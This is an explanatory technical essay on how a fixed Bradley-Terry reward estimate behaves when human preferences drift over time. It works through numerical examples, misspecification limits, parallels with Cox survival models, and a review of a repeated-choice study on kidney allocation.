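# What a fixed reward estimate converges to when the true preferences change over time

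## Fitting one reward to choices made at different times

Reward learning is a family of machine-learning methods that infer what people want from the choices they make. They produce a reward function, which gives each option, response or outcome a number meant to represent how much people prefer it. The best-known application is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which was used to train ChatGPT. Developers ask people to compare pairs of answers, fit a reward function to their choices, and then train the chatbot to give answers with a high reward.

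Preference data take weeks or months to collect, and people's preferences can change in that time. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes a typical contract with a data vendor as six weeks of weekly deliveries. Public voting sites collect choices for much longer. On Chatbot Arena, visitors compare answers from two anonymous chatbots, and *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) analyses a log of these comparisons spanning more than fifteen months. Preference drift is any change over time in the reward that generates a person's or a population's choices. The usual practice is to ignore drift and make a static fit, which means fitting a single time-independent reward to all the data.

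### From choices to a reward

Most reward learning from comparisons uses the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952. Each option has a positive strength, and the chance that a person picks A over B is A's strength divided by the sum of the two strengths. If we write each strength as e raised to the option's reward r, the formula becomes

P(A over B) = exp(r(A)) / [exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B))] = σ(r(A) − r(B)),

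where σ(z) = 1/(1 + exp(−z)) is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. The difference r(A) − r(B) is the reward gap. A gap of 0 means a coin toss, a gap of 1 gives A a 73% chance and a gap of 4 gives it 98%. Nothing but the gap matters. Adding 10 to every reward leaves every probability where it was, so pairwise choices cannot reveal whether both answers were good or both were poor.

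Fitting means searching for the reward function under which the recorded choices would have been most probable, a procedure called maximum likelihood. The probability of the whole record is the product of the probabilities of the single choices. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, and a minus sign turns the search for a maximum into a search for a minimum. The quantity to minimise is the logistic loss:

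L(r) = − Σ log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)).

Suppose the current estimate gives answer A a reward 2 higher than answer B. A choice of A then adds 0.13 to the loss, and a choice of B adds 2.13, because less likely choices add more. Choices of A push the estimated gap up, choices of B push it down, and the fit settles where the two effects balance. If a person with steady tastes picks A in 881 of 1,000 comparisons, the loss is smallest at a gap of 2, because that gap predicts that A is chosen with probability 0.881.

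The reward function is usually a language model with a small extra layer that outputs one number for each prompt and answer, so it can also score answers that nobody has compared. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) calls the Bradley-Terry model correctly specified when the real choice probabilities have the form σ(reward gap) for some reward. A model is misspecified when it cannot reproduce the process that generated the data.

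### From a reward to a policy

A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation; for a chatbot, the probability of each answer to each prompt. Developers train the policy to maximise

expected reward − τ × KL(policy, reference model).

The second term is a penalty based on the KL divergence, which measures how much one probability distribution differs from another and is zero when the two are identical. The reference model is normally the chatbot as it stood before this stage of training. The penalty is included because the fitted reward is only a proxy. Lambert describes how a policy optimized too hard for it can start repeating itself, switching languages or producing nonsense.

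For this objective, the best policy has a closed form. It multiplies the reference model's probability for each answer by exp(reward/τ) and rescales so that the probabilities add up to one. If the reference model produces answers A and B equally often and the fitted reward favours A by only 0.5, the trained policy gives A 62% of the time with τ = 1 and more than 99% of the time with τ = 0.1. When the penalty is weak, the sign of the reward gap therefore matters far more than its size. Halpern and colleagues warn that optimisation can magnify small errors in the fitted reward in this way.

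Direct preference optimisation (DPO) avoids fitting a separate reward function by inverting the closed form for the optimal policy. Every policy then corresponds to an implicit reward, which is τ times the logarithm of the ratio between the policy's probability of a response and the reference model's, plus a constant for each prompt that cancels when two responses to the same prompt are compared. Developers can therefore minimise the logistic loss by adjusting the policy directly. *Right Now, Wrong Then* (Son, Bankes and colleagues, 2025) points out that the implicit reward in DPO is as static as the explicit one in RLHF.

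Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) infers a person's reward function from demonstrations instead of verdicts. For example, an observer might watch a driver pass through a series of states (position, speed, the traffic around the car) and take an action in each. Inferring the reward requires a behavioural model, which is an assumed rule for how a reward function produces behaviour. According to *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024), most algorithms assume that the demonstrator either acts optimally or follows one of two noisier rules. A common noisy rule is Boltzmann rationality, under which the probability of an action is proportional to exp(β × Q), where β is the rationality coefficient and Q is the expected total reward from taking the action and then behaving optimally. At β = 0 the demonstrator acts at random, and as β grows the best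 action becomes nearly certain. With two options and no later consequences, the rule reduces to σ(β × reward gap), which is the Bradley-Terry model when β is 1. To score a candidate reward, the observer multiplies the probabilities of all the demonstrated actions under that reward. According to *Showing versus Doing* (2026), this requires the demonstrator's policy to depend only on the current state and to stay the same from the first step to the last.

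### What "fixed" assumes

The assumption in a static fit is that there is one reward function r such that, at every date t,

P(A over B at date t) = σ(r(A) − r(B)).

The date appears only on the left side of the formula. Son and colleagues replace r(prompt, answer) with r(prompt, answer, date), which turns it into a dynamic Bradley-Terry model.

A person's choices can vary even when the reward is fixed, because choices are random draws and because the questions can change. *Learner-based Concept Drift Detection* (Khan and Sadaoui, 2026), a survey of methods for data that change over time, distinguishes "virtual" drift, in which the inputs change, from "real" drift, in which the relation between input and label changes. A user who asks about gardening in spring and about taxes in autumn causes only virtual drift. The assumption of a fixed reward fails when the choice probability for the same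 prompt and the same two answers would be different in another month.

It also survives any change that raises or lowers all rewards together, and there is evidence that changes of roughly this kind happen. Chen and colleagues studied 1.26 million blind votes from Chatbot Arena on pairs of models whose versions never changed. Between May 2023 and August 2024, the share of voters who rated both answers bad averaged 17.1% and rose by 1.71 percentage points a month. The share also rose among votes from the same network address, so new voters do not explain the increase. Voters' standards for an acceptable answer rose, but the order of the models did not change, as the stronger model's share of the votes that named a winner showed no trend in 2024.

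This is limited reassurance for anyone who fits rewards to pairwise choices. The votes come from many people and prompts, so opposite shifts in taste could cancel out. The order of models could also stay stable even if voters came to want shorter answers from all of them.

Under this assumption, the logistic loss is a sum over comparisons, so their order does not affect it. If someone picks A for a year and then B for a year, the static fit is the same as if those choices had been shuffled at random. Halpern and colleagues observe that standard methods treat disagreement between annotators as noise around a common truth. These methods treat a person's disagreement with their own earlier choices in the same way.

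Lambert traces the assumption of a fixed reward to the origins of reinforcement learning in games and control problems, where a given action in a given state earns a fixed number. But human preferences, in Lambert's words, "constantly drift".

### How preferences move

Son and colleagues list new information, a change in who is answering, social influence and cultural trends as causes of preference drift. The shape of the change, as well as its cause, affects the result of a static fit.

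Sudden change happens at a single date. Khan and Sadaoui give the COVID-19 pandemic's effect on consumers as an example. Son and colleagues simulate sudden change by labeling a dataset with one reward model up to step 50, 65 or 80 of 100 and with a different one from then on.

Khan and Sadaoui divide gradual change into two kinds. A preference may pass through intermediate values, or the old and new preferences may coexist for a while, with the new one appearing more and more often. Someone whose reward gap slides from +2 to −2 makes nearly random choices while the gap is close to zero, whereas someone who alternates between the two values has a clear preference on any given day. *PEARL* (2026), which tests a method for selectively forgetting outdated preferences, argues that real drift is typically gradual and temporary, with people changing quickly when they discover a new field or their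 circumstances shift, and then settling. Its simulation therefore moves 75% of users to inverted rewards over three rounds and keeps everyone's rewards fixed for the next seven.

Cyclical change, such as seasonal spending, returns to where it began. *Characterizing Concept Drift* (Webb, Hyde and colleagues, 2015) proposes two measures that help distinguish it from a lasting change. Magnitude is the distance between the start and end of a drift, and path length is the total distance covered on the way. If the reward gap reverses once, from +2 to −2, both measures are 4. If it goes from +2 to −2 and back within a year, the path length is 8 but the magnitude is zero, so a check that compared only January with the following January would find nothing. When a person's preferences settle for good, the choices from before the change become an ever smaller part of the data, but with a seasonal taste,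 both kinds of choice keep arriving.

Preference change is induced when the deployed system causes it, and it can take any of these shapes. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) defines influence by comparison with the natural evolution of a person's reward function, which is the course it would take if the system did nothing. A policy influences the reward if it makes some other course more or less likely. A user might tire of long answers because life got busier, which is natural drift, or because a chatbot has given nothing else for months, which is induced change. The record of choices may look identical in the two cases.

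### A running example

One user might repeatedly compare a detailed answer with a brief one. It is realistic for users to have preferences about length. *What Wins a Vote?* (2026), a study of votes on the French government-backed site Compar:IA, cites several earlier findings that judgments of chatbot answers vary with length and verbosity.

The reward gap in favour of detail is +2 for the first 70% of the comparisons. The user's taste then reverses, and the gap is −2 for the last 30%. By the Bradley-Terry formula, the user picks the detailed answer with probability 0.881 before the reversal and 0.119 after it. In a record of 1,000 comparisons, the user would pick the detailed answer about 617 times in the first 700 and about 36 times in the last 300. Both before and after the reversal, the user goes against the current preference in about 12% of comparisons.

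The comparisons are evenly spaced, and more data means more comparisons over the same period in the same 70:30 proportion. A static fit estimates only one number, the gap between detailed and brief, and no value of it gives both 0.881 and 0.119, so the model is misspecified. The fit will still return a value, which will appear very precise with enough data.

### What to compare the estimate with

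When preferences don't change, there is one true reward gap, and an estimate's error is its distance from that gap. In the running example, at least three values could count as the true gap.

The current reward has a gap of −2. Son and colleagues judge a trained policy against this reward, measuring how much reward it loses under the preferences of the final date, when people will be using the policy.

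The time-average reward has a gap of 0.7 × 2 + 0.3 × (−2) = +0.8. The comparisons are evenly spaced, so averaging over comparisons gives the same result as averaging over the calendar. The two would differ if the user had made most of the comparisons in the first week. Because the logistic function is curved, a fit that weighs all comparisons equally may not give the same gap as the time-average reward, and finding out takes a calculation.

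The earliest reward has a gap of +2. Carroll and colleagues note that a developer who learns a reward once and then optimises it for a long time is in effect serving the person as they were at the start. Serving that earliest reward is one of eight objectives they compare for people whose preferences change, and they find drawbacks in all of them. Which reward a system should serve is partly a moral question, so data on choices cannot settle it.

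The error in a reward estimate depends on which reward it is compared with. Suppose a fit returned a gap of +0.8. The estimate matches the time average exactly. It is 1.2 below the earliest reward, but still ranks detailed answers first. It differs from the current reward by 2.8 and has the wrong sign, so a policy trained on it with a weak penalty would give long answers almost every time to a user who now prefers short ones.

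## The limit of the estimate when no fixed reward is correct

When people compare only two options, a static fit settles on the reward gap that reproduces the overall share of choices. In the running example, where the user's taste reverses after 70% of the comparisons, the detailed answer's share is

0.7 × 0.881 + 0.3 × 0.119 = 0.652.

A gap of log(0.652/0.348) = 0.63 predicts 0.652, and with unlimited data the fit returns exactly that gap. It matches none of the three candidates for the true gap (2 for the earliest reward, 0.8 for the time average and −2 for the current reward). It is closest to the time average and, like it, ranks the detailed answer first.

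The general rule follows from the logistic loss. If the average choice probability is p̄, the expected loss per comparison at a candidate gap δ is

−p̄ log σ(δ) − (1 − p̄) log(1 − σ(δ)).

The slope of this curve is σ(δ) − p̄, so the minimum is where σ(δ) = p̄. The estimate therefore converges to log[p̄/(1 − p̄)], the log-odds of the time-averaged choice probability.

The fit averages probabilities and then converts the result into a gap, whereas the time-average reward averages the gaps themselves. The results differ because the logistic curve flattens at both ends. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues, 2025) analyses this difference for groups of people with different rewards, and its formulas also apply here if we treat each date as a group. The paper proposes a correction based on the variance of the gaps, which works when the gaps are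 close together. In the running example, they are too far apart. The average gap of 0.8 predicts a probability of 0.690, and the correction lowers this to 0.553, well below the true average of 0.652.

The fit can even rank two options in the opposite order from the time average. Suppose a user mildly prefers detail (a gap of +1) for 75% of the comparisons and strongly prefers brevity (a gap of −4) for the remaining 25%. The time-average gap is −0.25, which favours brief answers. But the average probability of choosing detail is 0.553, so the fitted gap is +0.21, which favours detailed ones. This happens because a choice probability cannot fall below zero, which limits how far the later preference can lower the average, however strong it is.

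### The pseudo-true parameter

When no parameter value makes a model correct, the estimate converges to what statisticians call the pseudo-true parameter, the value that minimises the expected log loss. The standard reference is White's *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Misspecified Models* (*Econometrica*, 1982). White showed that the maximum-likelihood estimate from a wrong model still has a well-defined limit, though it may not be the quantity the analyst wanted. Peter Huber had published a related result on maximum likelihood in 1967, and Robert Berk a Bayesian one in 1966.

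For the running example, the expected loss of each candidate gap is as follows.

| Candidate gap | What it represents | Predicted share choosing detail | Expected loss per comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | current reward | 0.119 | 1.432 |
| 0.63 | static fit | 0.652 | 0.646 |
| 0.8 | time-average reward | 0.690 | 0.649 |
| 2 | earliest reward | 0.881 | 0.822 |

The same minimum can be described in terms of KL divergence. The expected loss is the entropy of the choices plus the KL divergence from the true choice probabilities to the fitted ones, averaged over the comparisons. The entropy is the randomness that would remain even if every choice probability were known. In the running example, entropy accounts for 0.365 of the 0.646, and the remaining 0.281 comes from ignoring the date. Since the entropy does not depend on the fitted reward, minimising the loss is the same as minimising the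 divergence. The static fit is therefore a projection, meaning the fixed reward whose predicted probabilities are closest to the true ones by this measure.

"Closest" here refers to predictions, and KL divergence gives confident mistakes especially heavy weight. A gap of 2 gives exactly the right probabilities for the first 70% of the choices, but it then gives brief answers only a 12% chance when the user picks them 88% of the time. The projection avoids such mistakes by making less confident predictions.

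### What more data does

More comparisons make the estimate more precise but don't change the value it converges to. By the usual formula, the 95% error bar around 0.63 is ±0.41 with 100 comparisons, ±0.13 with 1,000 and ±0.013 with 100,000. The interval contains the time average of 0.8 with 100 comparisons but not with 1,000 or more, and none of the three intervals comes near the current gap of −2.

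The error bars can be wrong too. White warns that standard significance tests are invalid when the model is misspecified, and provides robust versions. For 1,000 comparisons in the running example, the usual standard error is 0.066, but over many repetitions of the same reversal, the estimates would have a standard deviation of only 0.045. The usual standard error is too large because its formula counts part of the reversal as random variation. A corrected error bar describes the spread around 0.63 more accurately, but 0.63 is still wrong for the user's current preferences.

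Bayesian methods have the same problem. A Bayesian analyst starts with a prior distribution over possible rewards and updates it with each choice to get a posterior. In *The Missing Coefficients*, Shen, Wu and colleagues (2026) use this approach to infer from a user's pairwise choices how much weight the user gives to different qualities of an answer. They prove that, as comparisons accumulate, the posterior concentrates on the minimiser of the expected log loss even if the Bradley-Terry model is wrong. The choice of prior doesn't matter in the limit, as long as the prior gives some probability to every region of the possible weights. In the running example, an analyst who started with equal odds on gaps of 0.63 and −2 would, after 1,000 comparisons, hold odds of roughly 10^341 to 1 against −2, the user's current gap.

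The proof assumes that the comparisons are independent draws from a single distribution. Data from a user whose preferences drift satisfy this if the date counts as part of the draw, as it does when a developer samples comparisons at random from a finished archive. According to a review by Shalizi, White's later monograph on dependent and heterogeneous data also covers cases in which the estimate doesn't converge even to the best approximation. Drift can cause this. If a user's taste reversed every time the record doubled in length, the overall share of detailed choices would keep rising and falling, and the estimate would never converge.

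### Several features at once

Most reward models take many properties of an answer into account. Suppose the reward is a weighted sum of features such as length, tone and the presence of citations. Let θ be the list of weights and x the difference between the features of answers A and B, so that the reward gap is θ·x, the sum of each weight times its feature difference. At date t the true weights are θ_t, and that date supplies a share w_t of the data. Setting the slope of the expected loss to zero gives

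Σ w_t E_t[(σ(θ·x) − σ(θ_t·x)) x] = 0,

where the sum runs over dates and E_t is the average over the pairs that people compared at date t. The fitted probabilities are too high at some dates and too low at others, and the condition requires these errors to cancel over the whole record for every feature.

The equation has no general closed-form solution, but a simple approximation exists when drift is small. The logistic curve is then almost straight between θ·x and θ_t·x, and the difference in probability is about equal to the slope of the curve times the difference in the gap:

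σ(θ·x) − σ(θ_t·x) ≈ s_t(x) × (θ − θ_t)·x, where s_t(x) = σ(θ_t·x)(1 − σ(θ_t·x)).

Putting this into the condition turns it into Σ w_t H_t (θ − θ_t) ≈ 0, where H_t = E_t[s_t(x) x xᵀ]. Solving for θ gives

θ ≈ (Σ w_t H_t)⁻¹ Σ w_t H_t θ_t.

H_t is the information matrix of date t, which measures how precisely a typical comparison from that date determines each combination of weights. The static fit is thus roughly an average of the rewards people had during the period, in which a date counts more if it supplied more data or more informative data.

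The share w_t depends on the volume of labelling, not on how long a preference lasted. If the developer in the running example had collected comparisons at twice the rate after the reversal, the later preference would make up 46% of the data instead of 30%, and the fitted gap would drop from 0.63 to 0.12. At three times the rate, the gap would be −0.19, and the fit would rank brief answers first. The user's preferences are the same in all three cases. A developer who increases the labelling budget before a product launch also changes which people's or which month's preferences the reward represents.

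The slope s_t(x) gives the most weight to comparisons on which the user is nearly undecided. It is 0.25 at a gap of 0, 0.105 at a gap of 2 and 0.018 at a gap of 4. A period of strong preferences therefore affects the estimate less than an equally long period of mild ones. If the gap is 2.5 for half the comparisons and 1.5 for the other half, the time average is 2 but the static fit converges to 1.91. The approximation gives 1.82. It gets the direction of the shift right but makes the shift about twice as large as it should be, because it measures the slope at θ_t instead of between θ_t and θ. For the full reversal in the running example, the slopes at +2 and −2 are equal, so the approximation misses the shift and returns the time average of 0.8, while the exact answer is 0.63.

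A near-tie is informative only if the two answers differ. Jourdan, Yüce and Flammarion (2025), in *Learning Parametric Distributions from Samples and Preferences*, derive the same σ(1 − σ) weight in a different setting and point out that preferences between samples of similar quality add very little information. The factor x xᵀ in H_t reconciles this with the large weight on near-ties. Two almost identical answers have an x close to zero, so they contribute almost nothing even though the user is about equally likely to choose either. Comparisons have the most influence when the answers are very different but the user finds it hard to choose, as between a thorough but rude reply and a friendly but vague one.

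Since H_t is a matrix, the average mixes the features, and a fitted weight can fall outside the range of its true values. Suppose that in each comparison a user chooses between a detailed and a brief answer, exactly one of which contains citations. The user likes detail (+2) for the first half of the comparisons, dislikes it (−2) for the second half, and never cares about citations. In the first half, the detailed answer has the citations in 80% of the pairs. The developer then switches to a new chatbot, and in the second half the brief answer has the citations in 80% of the pairs.

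Over both halves combined, the user chose the answer with citations 73% of the time, because it was usually the detailed answer when the user liked detail and the brief answer when the user liked brevity. The best fit with fixed weights therefore puts 0 on detail and 0.99 on citations, although the user's true weight on citations was 0 throughout. A policy trained on this reward would fill its answers with citations, which the user doesn't care about, and would ignore length, the one thing the user has always cared about.

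### Mixtures of Bradley-Terry models

A static fit can reproduce the pooled choice probabilities exactly when there are two options, but usually can't when there are three or more. In a Bradley-Terry model, the log-odds of A over C must equal the log-odds of A over B plus the log-odds of B over C. Pooling across dates averages the probabilities rather than the log-odds, so the pooled probabilities usually don't satisfy this equation.

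Shirali and colleagues prove this with an equivalent test. If a Bradley-Terry model generated the choices, the product of the probabilities that 1 beats 2, 2 beats 3, and 3 beats 1 equals the product for the reverse cycle. They take an equal mixture of two groups whose rewards for the three options are (1, 2, 3) and (1, 2, 4). Each group passes the test on its own, but the mixture's two products are 0.0478 and 0.0491, so no single reward function can reproduce its choices.

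The mismatch is larger for the user in the running example. If we add a medium-length answer whose reward is always halfway between the other two, the reward difference between neighbouring lengths is 1 before the reversal and −1 after it. Over the whole record, the user picks detailed over medium with probability 0.592, and medium over brief with the same probability. Each probability corresponds to log-odds of 0.37, so together they imply a reward gap of 0.75 between detailed and brief, whereas the direct comparison implies a gap of 0.63.

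The limit of the fit therefore depends on which pairs the developer asks about. If people compare only neighbouring lengths, the fitted gap between detailed and brief is 0.75. If they compare all three pairs equally often, it is 0.67, and if they compare only detailed with brief, it is 0.63. Shen and colleagues likewise conclude that, for misspecified preference models in general, the pool of comparisons affects the value the estimate converges to as well as its precision. When the true reward is fixed and the model is correct, the choice of pairs affects only the precision.

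A developer could in principle detect drift from this inconsistency, but the signal is weak. Detecting the difference between 0.75 and 0.63 at two standard errors would take about 3,600 comparisons of each pair. If the records are dated, the developer can detect drift much more easily by comparing early choices with late ones. In the running example, a few dozen comparisons from each period would reveal the reversal.

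### Other losses, other limits

Different sensible fitting methods agree in the limit when the model is correct, but each has its own pseudo-true parameter when the model is wrong. *Nonparametric LLM Evaluation from Preference Data* (Frauen, Deviyani and colleagues, 2026), a paper on ranking chatbots, describes an alternative to maximum likelihood. The method converts the choice probabilities for each prompt into log-odds, then uses least squares to find the scores whose differences best match them. If the Bradley-Terry model holds, this recovers the Bradley-Terry scores. A developer could do the same for each date and average the results, which in the running example would give the time-average gap of 0.8.

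Reversing the direction of the KL divergence has the same effect when there are two options. The fit then minimises the divergence from the fitted probabilities to the true ones, and the minimum lies where the fitted log-odds equal the average of the true log-odds, which is again 0.8. The difference between 0.63 and 0.8 therefore comes partly from a technical choice that few developers make with drift in mind.

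The logistic loss has a practical advantage, though, because it works on single choices. The alternatives need dated choices, with many comparisons at each date to estimate the choice probability. Without dates, the user who reverses from +2 to −2 produces the same record of detailed and brief choices as a user with a constant gap of 0.63. Their time-average gaps differ, but no method can tell the two users apart from that record, however large it is.

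Shirali and colleagues construct a loss that recovers the average reward from choices alone, provided that a member of every group judges every pair. The loss uses only the pairs on which all groups agree. When they agree, the log-odds of their joint choice equal the sum of their reward gaps, and dividing by the number of groups gives the average. But discarding the other pairs wastes a lot of data. A developer could treat dates as groups by asking a user the same question on ten evenly spaced dates. In the running example, seven of the dates would fall before the reversal and three after it, and all ten answers would agree in only about one case in 1,400. Shirali and colleagues prove that with more than three groups, every loss that trains the policy directly and reaches the average reward must discard the disagreements.

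They also measured how much the choice of loss matters, using simulated annotators who liked long, short or medium-length text. A standard reward model ranked 89.6% of test pairs in the same order as the average reward, and a model trained with the consensus loss did so for 93.9%. The improvement is modest, and the experiment left out the method's main drawback, since the researchers redrew the simulated labels for each pair until all three types agreed. When tastes conflict only mildly on a pair, a standard reward model will often rank it in the same order as the average reward.

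### A precedent in survival analysis

Medical statisticians worked through a very similar problem decades ago in survival analysis, which studies how long people go before an event such as death. Its most widely used tool, the Cox model, compares hazards. A hazard is the rate of deaths at a given moment among the people still alive, and a treatment with a hazard ratio of 0.5 halves it. The model assumes that this ratio stays the same throughout follow-up, although real treatments can wear off or take time to work.

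The similarity extends to the formulas. At each death, the Cox model gives every patient still at risk a probability of being the one who dies, which is

exp(β × Z_i) / Σ exp(β × Z_j),

where Z describes the patient (for example, 1 for treated and 0 for untreated), β is the logarithm of the hazard ratio, and the sum runs over all the patients at risk. With two patients at risk this is the Bradley-Terry formula, with a death in place of a choice. Fitting a constant β to an effect that varies over time is the counterpart of a static fit.

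In 1986 Struthers and Kalbfleisch showed that the estimate from an incorrect Cox model converges to the solution of an equation, which Lin gives in an honours thesis, *Estimation of the primary hazard ratio* (2007). The equation balances the characteristics of the patients who die against those the model predicts, summed over the whole follow-up period, just as the condition for θ balances choices over all dates.

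The limit depends on the pattern of censoring, which occurs when a patient leaves the study, or the study ends, before the event has happened. *Efficient and Debiased Learning of Average Hazard Under Non-Proportional Hazards* (2026) describes the limit as a weighted average of the changing log hazard ratio, with weights that depend on each study's censoring and length of follow-up. Two trials of a drug can therefore give different hazard ratios even if its biological effects are identical in both. Suppose a drug halves the death rate for one year and then has no effect. A trial that stops after a year will give a hazard ratio of 0.5. A longer trial in which half the observed deaths occur in the first year will give roughly 0.71.

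This happens even when patients drop out for reasons unrelated to their health. *The built-in selection bias of hazard ratios formalized using structural causal models* explains that the Cox estimate averages the log hazard ratio over the observed death times, and even independent censoring changes which deaths a study observes. Reward learning data are censored in a similar way when people stop visiting a voting site or vendors' contracts end. If users leave at random, the remaining data are still a fair sample of preferences at each date, but the departures change how much weight each date gets, which shifts the fitted reward.

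Lin's calculations concern a treatment with a constant effect and a second, unrelated characteristic whose effect jumps from one value to another partway through. Fitting constants to both also biases the estimate for the treatment, by an amount that depends on the censoring. Bradley-Terry fits behave in the same way. Suppose the user from before still reverses from +2 to −2 on detail halfway through the comparisons, but now also values citations at a constant 1. Suppose too that the detailed and the brief answer are always equally likely to contain the citations, which removes the coincidence that caused trouble before. The static fit still gives citations a weight of 0.45, less than half the true value, because the user's preference for detail changed.

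Statisticians responded by deliberately choosing which average to estimate. Lin reports that Xu and O'Quigley proposed an estimator in 2000 whose limit is a weighted average of the effect over time and does not depend on the censoring. *Robust inverse probability weighted estimators for doubly truncated Cox regression* makes explicit that when the effect varies, the limit of a weighted estimator depends on the weight function the analyst picks. A developer with dated comparisons can likewise weight each period by its length instead of by the number of labels it produced. In the version of the running example where the labelling rate triples after the reversal, this would move the fitted gap from −0.19 back to 0.63.

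## Preference change mistaken for noisy choice

A static fit doesn't account for when each choice was made, so changes in preference are fitted as noise, which lowers the estimate of the rationality coefficient β. This coefficient multiplies the reward gap in the choice model. When the gap is 2, a person with β = 1 picks the better option 88% of the time, compared with 62% for a person with β = 0.25.

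Choices reveal only the product of β and the reward gap. A person with β = 1 and a gap of 2 makes each choice with the same probability as a person with β = 0.5 and a gap of 4. To estimate β, a developer must fix the scale of the reward, for example by setting the weight of one feature to 1. For most reward models, developers instead set β to 1 and leave the scale free, so noisy choices show up as small reward gaps.

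### How drift lowers β

Suppose the developer in the running example sets the reward's scale using the period before the user's taste reverses, when the gap is 2 and β is 1. The static fit to the whole record gives 0.63 for the product of β and the gap, so with the gap fixed at 2, the estimate of β falls to 0.31. This makes the user look careless, even though they chose just as consistently after the reversal as before it.

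Even a little new data lowers the estimate. If 10% of the comparisons come from after the reversal, β falls to 0.71. At 40% it is 0.15, and at 50% it is zero, the same value as if the user had chosen at random.

For preferences that wander instead of reversing, there is a convenient approximation. Suppose the gap between two options varies over time with a normal distribution that has mean μ and standard deviation s. The static fit then converges to roughly

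μ / √(1 + 0.346 s²).

Zeger, Liang and Albert published this result in *Biometrics* in 1988, for medical data in which patients differ from one another. Here, dates take the place of patients. The derivation replaces the logistic curve σ(z) with a very similar one, Φ(0.588z), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Averaging this curve over normally distributed gaps gives exactly another Φ curve, with its argument divided by √(1 + 0.346s²), where 0.346 is 0.588². Switching back to the logistic curve gives the formula.

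With a mean gap of 2 and s = 2, the formula gives 2/1.54 = 1.30. Numerical integration gives 1.24, so the approximation is slightly high. If we treat the mean gap as the true gap, β appears to be about 0.62. This user would prefer the other option on 16% of dates.

When drift is normally distributed, the fitted gap always has the same sign as μ because the distribution is symmetric around its mean. Lopsided drift can reverse the sign, as it did for the user who mildly preferred detail most of the time and strongly preferred brevity the rest.

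Even with normal drift, no single β describes the whole record, because s differs between pairs. If the reward is a weighted sum of features, s² equals xᵀΣx, where x is the difference between the two answers' features and Σ is the covariance matrix of the weights over time. If a pair differs only in features whose weights stay constant, s = 0 and the estimated reward difference doesn't shrink.

Uneven shrinkage can change the ranking. Suppose people compare answers A and B only with a third answer, C. A's reward is always 1.5 higher than C's. B's reward is 2 higher than C's on average, but this gap has a standard deviation of 2, so the fit shrinks it to 1.24 and ranks A above B, although B has the higher average reward.

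### Is a lower β harmless?

Drift may matter even to someone who only needs the ranking of options. It would be harmless to them if it only lowered β and a wrong β left the ranking intact.

An observer who infers a person's reward from behaviour may be wrong about β, the parameter that sets how noisy the person's choices are. *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2023) proves that if the person is Boltzmann-rational, the observer has unlimited data, and β is the only error, the inferred reward still ranks all policies in the same order as the true one. Intuitively, a wrong β multiplies every reward by the same positive number. The paper also proves that no other error in the Boltzmann model has this guarantee.

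The argument fails because drift usually does more than lower β. A mistake about β can explain the fit only if the fitted reward is a positive multiple of the true reward, and whether it is depends on which reward counts as true. In the running example, the fitted gap of 0.63 is 0.31 times the earliest gap and 0.79 times the time-average gap, so the fit ranks the answers correctly by either standard. But it is −0.31 times the current gap, and because β has to be positive, no correction to β will make the fit rank brief answers first, as the user now does.

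With more than two options, the argument can also fail for the time average. A and B above have different shrinkage factors, so no single multiplier converts the average reward into the fitted one.

Son and colleagues observed the wrong ranking in experiments with language models. When the simulated change came late in the record, little of the data reflected the new preference, and methods that assume a fixed reward learned the old one. These methods were as much as 20 percentage points less accurate at predicting current preferences than a method that gives recent data more weight.

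The last step of the argument is also doubtful. A correct ranking isn't always enough, because policy training with a KL penalty depends on how far apart the rewards are as well as on their order.

### What repeated questions reveal about real people

*Moral Change or Noise?* (Keswani, Cousins and colleagues, 2025) is the largest study of this problem in AI alignment. Members of the public decided which of two hypothetical patients should receive the only available kidney. They saw eight features of each patient, including years on the waiting list, number of dependent children, expected gain in life years and past violent crimes.

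The researchers invited participants to five sessions, spaced about 45 hours apart on average. The analysis covers the 404 of 1,410 participants who gave valid responses in at least three sessions. Each session had 60 comparisons. Six of the scenarios appeared twice in every session, with the order of the features and the positions of the patients shuffled to make the repeats harder to recognise.

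On average, participants changed their answer to a repeated scenario 6–20% of the time, depending on the scenario. They were least consistent when each patient was better on several features. These figures alone are not evidence of changing preferences, because someone with fixed preferences and a reward gap between about 1.4 and 2.8 would go against their usual answer just as often.

Keswani and colleagues argue that the inconsistency is more than random noise because it was associated with the scenario's difficulty for the participant, the number of features the participant relied on and their response time. The association with difficulty is weak evidence, because the study measures difficulty by how close the fitted reward gap is to zero, and the Bradley-Terry model with a fixed reward already predicts more inconsistency when the gap is small.

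Their analysis of change over time is more informative. They fitted a separate model to each participant's choices in each session and measured how often two sessions' models agreed on 10,000 random comparisons, correcting for chance agreement. The models agreed less when the sessions were further apart (correlation −0.12). They once describe this correlation as positive in the text, but correctly describe it as negative in the figure caption. Noise that is equally strong in every session would make the models disagree, but not more so as the time between sessions increased. However, the correlation is weak, and the sessions spanned only a week or two.

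The researchers then divided participants at the median on two measures: how consistently they answered repeated scenarios, and how well their session models agreed.

| Group | Answers to repeated scenarios | Models from different sessions | Participants | Typical pattern |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C1 | stable | stable | 147 | relied increasingly on their most important feature |
| C2 | stable | unstable | 49 | also relied increasingly on their most important feature |
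| C3 | unstable | stable | 55 | used many features throughout |
| C4 | unstable | unstable | 153 | used many features and changed their relative importance |

The pattern in C4 looks most like preference change, but noise could produce much of it. Each session model rests on about 60 choices and eight features, so noisy choices alone would make the estimated weights jump from session to session. The study reports that the total shift in C4's weights rose over the sessions, with a correlation of 0.74. But that total is a running sum of squared changes, so it can never fall, and noise alone would also make it rise.

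Instability made participants harder to predict. A Bradley-Terry model with a neural network as its reward function, trained on each participant's own data, had an error rate 16 percentage points higher in C4 than in C1. For a version of the language model GPT-2 trained on everyone's data together, the difference was 5 percentage points. Noise in participants' choices would also raise the error rate.

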